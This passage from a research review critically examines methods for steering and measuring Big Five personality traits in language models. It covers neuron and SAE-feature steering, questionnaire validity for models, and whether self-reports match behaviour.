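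Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's personality depends on the situation, but the neurons might instead track the topic. An extravert asked about music may describe a concert crowd, while an introvert describes an evening with headphones. A neuron that responds to crowds would count as an Extraversion neuron for music but not for pensions. Similar topics would have similar sets of neurons under either explanation, because they share both vocabulary and social demands.

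A second analysis has the same problem. Wei and colleagues took four topics within one trait, with 1,200 questions each, and found that the answers formed a distinct cluster for each topic. They used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the directions that best separate the topics. Differences in vocabulary could produce such clusters without any difference in personality.

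### What IRIS gains from the topics

To steer an answer to a new question, IRIS first compares how neurons fire for the two opposite characters on that question. It then measures the cosine similarity between this difference and each topic's stored vector, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. A softmax function converts the 30 similarities into weights that add up to 1:

$$e_t = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{30}\exp(\text{sim}_u)}$$

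IRIS raises the activations of each topic's neurons for the desired pole as NPTI does, but multiplies the change by $e_t$. It switches off a topic's opposing neurons only if that topic's weight is above 0.10.

This formula gives all 30 topics almost equal weight. If the similarities range from 0.1 to 0.3, the best match gets only 22% more weight than the worst, and every weight is close to 1/30, or 0.033. Even a perfectly matched topic would get a weight above 0.10 only if the other 29 had an average similarity below about −0.17, which is unlikely for topics within the same trait. Wei and colleagues found that fluency hardly changed when they raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, as we would expect if no weight reached either value. Unless their code sharpens the weights in a way that isn't in the formula, IRIS nearly averages all 30 sets.

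The ranking of the topics contains some information. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to label each question's topic and checked whether that topic was among the two that IRIS weighted most. By chance this would happen 6.7% of the time. On PersonalityBench it happened between 13% and 21% of the time for four traits, but 6.1% for Agreeableness.

They also compared IRIS with NPTI on SPBench, a new test with three questions for every combination of trait and topic. It uses the same scale as PersonalityBench, where 6 means no effect. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

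| Trait | PersonalityBench, NPTI | PersonalityBench, IRIS | SPBench, NPTI | SPBench, IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.36 | 8.82 | 9.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.09 | 8.51 | 8.66 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.90 | 9.58 | 9.63 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.94 | 9.53 | 9.59 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.63 | 9.04 | 9.33 |
| Average | 9.43 | 9.59 | 9.09 | 9.26 |

On PersonalityBench, IRIS leads only because of Openness, and NPTI is slightly better on average for the other four traits. On SPBench, IRIS is ahead on all five traits, by 0.05 to 0.29 points.

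Even if IRIS's lead is reliable, it may not come from matching the topic. With nearly equal topic weights, a neuron that belongs to all 30 sets is pushed at full strength, while one that belongs to three gets about a tenth of that. IRIS would then push hardest on neurons that distinguish the two characters whatever the topic. If this explains its lead, the result is evidence for general personality neurons, which is nearly the opposite of what Wei and colleagues conclude. They could test this by giving every topic exactly the same weight, or by using the sets for the wrong topics.

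NPTI's own SPBench score is probably the best evidence here that the effect recurs across topics. NPTI uses one set of neurons per pole for all 30 topics and still averages 9.09, about the same as a detailed prompt's 9.10. But the test questions resemble the ones used to select the neurons, since a language model wrote both sets to bring out the same traits.

Wei and colleagues also looked for topics on which steering with IRIS worked unusually well or badly. They standardised the ratings and averaged them by topic. The highest topic average for each trait was between 0.74 and 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, but each average comes from only six answers, three for each pole. If topics made no difference, the highest of 30 such averages would still typically be about 0.8. Some of the low averages are harder to explain by chance, especially −1.64 for Neuroticism on history and nostalgia.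 Wei and colleagues suggest that factual topics lead to calmer answers.

### Matching the answers of real people

PersonalityBench rewards extremes, but most people are somewhere in the middle on most traits. A test of alignment with real people is therefore more demanding. The model has to answer the IPIP-NEO-300, the questionnaire behind PersonalityBench, as a particular person did. Zheng and colleagues report results for 300 people. Lower scores are better, and the total adds up the five traits:

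| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Total |
|---|---|
| NPTI | 3.50 |
| PAS, which adjusts attention heads | 4.41 |
| Prompt with examples | 5.96 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | 6.64 |
| DPN-LE | 6.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 7.03 |

NPTI's total is about half of DPN-LE's, but NPTI had information that DPN-LE didn't. Like PAS, it used each person's scores on the IPIP-NEO-120, a shorter version of the questionnaire, to decide which units to change and how. Knowing that a person scored high on Extraversion and low on Neuroticism makes it much easier to predict that person's other answers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether NPTI found better neurons or just had better information. Zheng and colleagues took NPTI's result from Deng and colleagues' paper, so the two methods have not been tested with equal access to those scores.

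DPN-LE's weighted and unweighted versions have identical scores, to two decimal places, on every trait except Neuroticism. This is puzzling because the two versions should change the model differently at any strength above zero. Zheng and colleagues searched extensively for the best settings for this test, and the range of strengths they list for their experiments starts at zero. The search may have chosen zero for the other four traits, in which case those scores describe the unmodified model. Multiple-choice answers are also coarse, so they may have hidden small differences between the versions.

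Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that DPN-LE aligns less well with individuals and attribute this to its sparse changes. That may be right, but the unequal access to data is enough to explain a large gap. They could separate the two explanations by using each person's IPIP-NEO-120 scores to set DPN-LE's strength for each trait.

There is somewhat better evidence that directions in the residual stream carry over to another questionnaire. Feng and colleagues rewrote the 44 items of the original Big Five Inventory as scenarios and had a language model rate the steered model's answers. They did this because a model's ratings of itself often differ from its behaviour, which is a problem for any test that relies on questionnaire answers. For most of their vectors, the correlation between steering strength and the matching trait score was above 0.9. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate"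 raised both Extraversion and Agreeableness.

### Are personality questionnaires valid for models?

A questionnaire that works for people may measure something else in a language model. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if its answers relate to the underlying trait in the same way in different groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this holds between people and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

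The models first answered a 50-item questionnaire, and their answers were compared with those of about a million people. Each respondent was scored on how much higher they rated on a trait when measured by ordinary items than by reverse-keyed items, whose scores were reversed first. Someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 4, while the average person scores close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5, so they tended to agree with opposite statements. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people but not clearly outside the human range.

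Sühr and colleagues then had each model complete the BFI-2 as 100 different characters. In people, the 60 items fall into five clear groups, one per trait. None of the three models reproduced this pattern. They also measured how well the answers fitted a structure with three facets per trait, using an index on which 0.95 or more is considered good. People's answers scored 0.90, and GPT-4's scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

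Yet GPT-4's Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.90, slightly above the human figure of 0.87. The items on every scale could correlate this strongly without measuring that scale's trait if a model gave flattering answers for pleasant characters and unflattering answers for unpleasant ones.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models answer two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instructions. A model passed only if its scores for a trait agreed across the two questionnaires, correlated clearly less with its scores for other traits, and related to 11 other psychological tests the way people's scores do. Some models passed under some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions.

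The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sühr and colleagues examined how individual items group together, which Serapio-García and colleagues examined only as a side question. A scale's total score can follow the expected patterns even if its items don't group as they do in people, because adding up many items averages out some of their oddities. The studies also used different models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the PaLM models in the other study may be better at simulating a range of people, or that its 300-item questionnaire may be more reliable than the BFI-2.

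Both studies had to give the models characters to play so that their answers would vary. Without characters, Sühr and colleagues got almost the same answers every time, even at a high sampling temperature, which left too little variation to analyse. The characters had descriptions such as "I love to hike", which say little about personality. The results therefore mainly show how well a model simulates a population, rather than whether it has a lasting personality of its own.

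Most of Serapio-García and colleagues' evidence also compares one set of questionnaire answers with another. However, when they prompted models for particular trait levels, the prompts also changed the social media posts the models wrote. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, says the style of a model's responses can mimic human traits, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has those traits.

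### Self-reports and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what models report about themselves with how they behave. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model is told that some of 32 cards carry penalties and chooses how many to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measure stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

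Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human research predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models tended to match the predicted direction more often. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly above chance, matching it in 82% of all its links.

This test may have been too hard for the models to pass. Han and colleagues looked for links between self-reports and behavior within each model, across runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random seed. In people, such links come from lasting differences between individuals. A single model's self-reports may vary little between runs, and much of that variation is probably noise. There's no reason a random rise in reported Extraversion in one run should predict how many cards the model turns over in another.

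Han and colleagues' persona experiment is more convincing because it creates a large difference in self-reports. They prompted models to be agreeable and then tried to tell these runs from ordinary ones. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported Agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the agreeable persona by at least 36, while a similar rise in giving way to the user's opinion multiplied them by at most 1.4. A kind person can still hold firm on a moral question, which might explain the weak result for giving way. It would not explain why a persona with strong self-regulation also failed to change risk-taking on the card task.

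These results came from prompts, and changing neurons might work better. Still, they affect how we should read NPTI's high scores, because the answers to PersonalityBench's hypothetical questions describe behaviour that never takes place. When a model says it would "join the group class", its tone is real behaviour of a kind, but its stated choice is closer to a self-report than to a decision in a task. An obvious next experiment is to change the Agreeableness neurons and repeat the moral dilemmas.

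### Following one feature from text to social tasks

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, ran the most complete series of tests so far, although on SAE features instead of neurons. They found one feature for each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and tested the same five on several kinds of material.

Zhang and colleagues began with 500 pairs of sentences per trait. The two sentences in each pair describe the same situation but opposite reactions to it. For example, when stuck in traffic before an important meeting, one person feels hopeless and the other looks for practical solutions. Using the same situation removes the most obvious differences in topic, which remain in NPTI's free-form answers. They kept features that were active in at least 80 more of the 500 sentences for one pole than for the other, and in at least 20% of the sentences for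 one of the poles.

Next they steered the model with each candidate at seven strengths, including zero, on six open questions, one for each facet of the trait. They kept a feature if the answers moved clearly from one pole to the other on just one of the six questions, so a feature that affected a single facet could represent the whole trait. A language model judged the features first, and psychologists checked its decisions. In a separate comparison on 723 candidates, the model accepted 286, a panel of three psychologists accepted 138, and 103 were accepted by both. The panel therefore rejected nearly two thirds of the features that the model accepted.

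Zhang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite all the sentences with different words and grammar. They also tested the features on TRAIT, a benchmark in which the model advises a user and chooses between options that reflect high or low levels of a trait. The first two columns of numbers below show how many more of the 500 sentences activated the high-pole feature than the low-pole feature. The last three show the share of valid TRAIT answers that were high-trait options.

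| Trait | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences | Feature lowered | No change | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All five features still distinguish the poles after rewriting, so they don't depend entirely on particular words. But the gap for Neuroticism shrinks by almost half, and Openness is not far above the minimum of 80. Rewriting also leaves the tone much the same. In one example, "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement". The Extraversion feature often peaks on words such as "energy", "enthusiasm" and "joy", so it may track liveliness more than sociability. The Conscientiousness feature nearly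 always peaks at the full stop, which reveals little about what it detects. It can't just be detecting punctuation, because it was active in 347 of the conscientious sentences and only 31 of the careless ones.

On TRAIT, every score moves in the intended direction. The effect is large for Neuroticism and Extraversion, but the two Openness scores are less than three percentage points apart, a gap that chance could produce even with a thousand questions. Conscientiousness has the largest gap on the rewritten sentences but a small effect on advice, partly because the unmodified model already chooses the conscientious option 87% of the time.

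Between 94% and 99% of the answers were still coherent and included a clear choice. A method that adds the average difference between contrasting texts to the residual stream raised the Neuroticism score to 0.93, but only 14% of its answers were valid. In one failure, the model kept repeating "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation". A detailed personality prompt had a larger effect than the features on Extraversion and Openness, and a smaller effect on the other three traits.

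Finally, Zhang and colleagues used SocialEval, which measures a model's accuracy on questions about social situations, grouped by ability. They argue that each feature has a mix of benefits and drawbacks consistent with research on people. For instance, raising Extraversion increased accuracy on expressive skill from 45% to 52% and on perspective-taking from 51% to 54%, but reduced it on goal regulation from 39% to 29%.

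Other results fit less well. Raising the Extraversion feature also lowered teamwork from 61% to 57% and conversational skill from 59% to 54%, although one would expect a sociable character to do better at both. Accuracy on ethical competence was 63% with the feature lowered and 36% with it raised, one of the largest changes for this feature, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. Moving the Neuroticism feature from its lowered to its raised setting improved the capacity for social warmth by nine percentage points, while the same change to the Agreeableness feature improved it by only one.

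Some of the apparent benefits are also based on very few questions. The scores for artistic skill under Extraversion are 46%, 62% and 77%, which correspond to 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. Organisational skill appears to have only 11 questions. With so many abilities and such a large literature on personality, researchers who have already seen a pattern can easily find studies that fit it. They could run a stronger test by recording the expected direction of change for every ability in advance and comparing the five features with random SAE features at the same strength.
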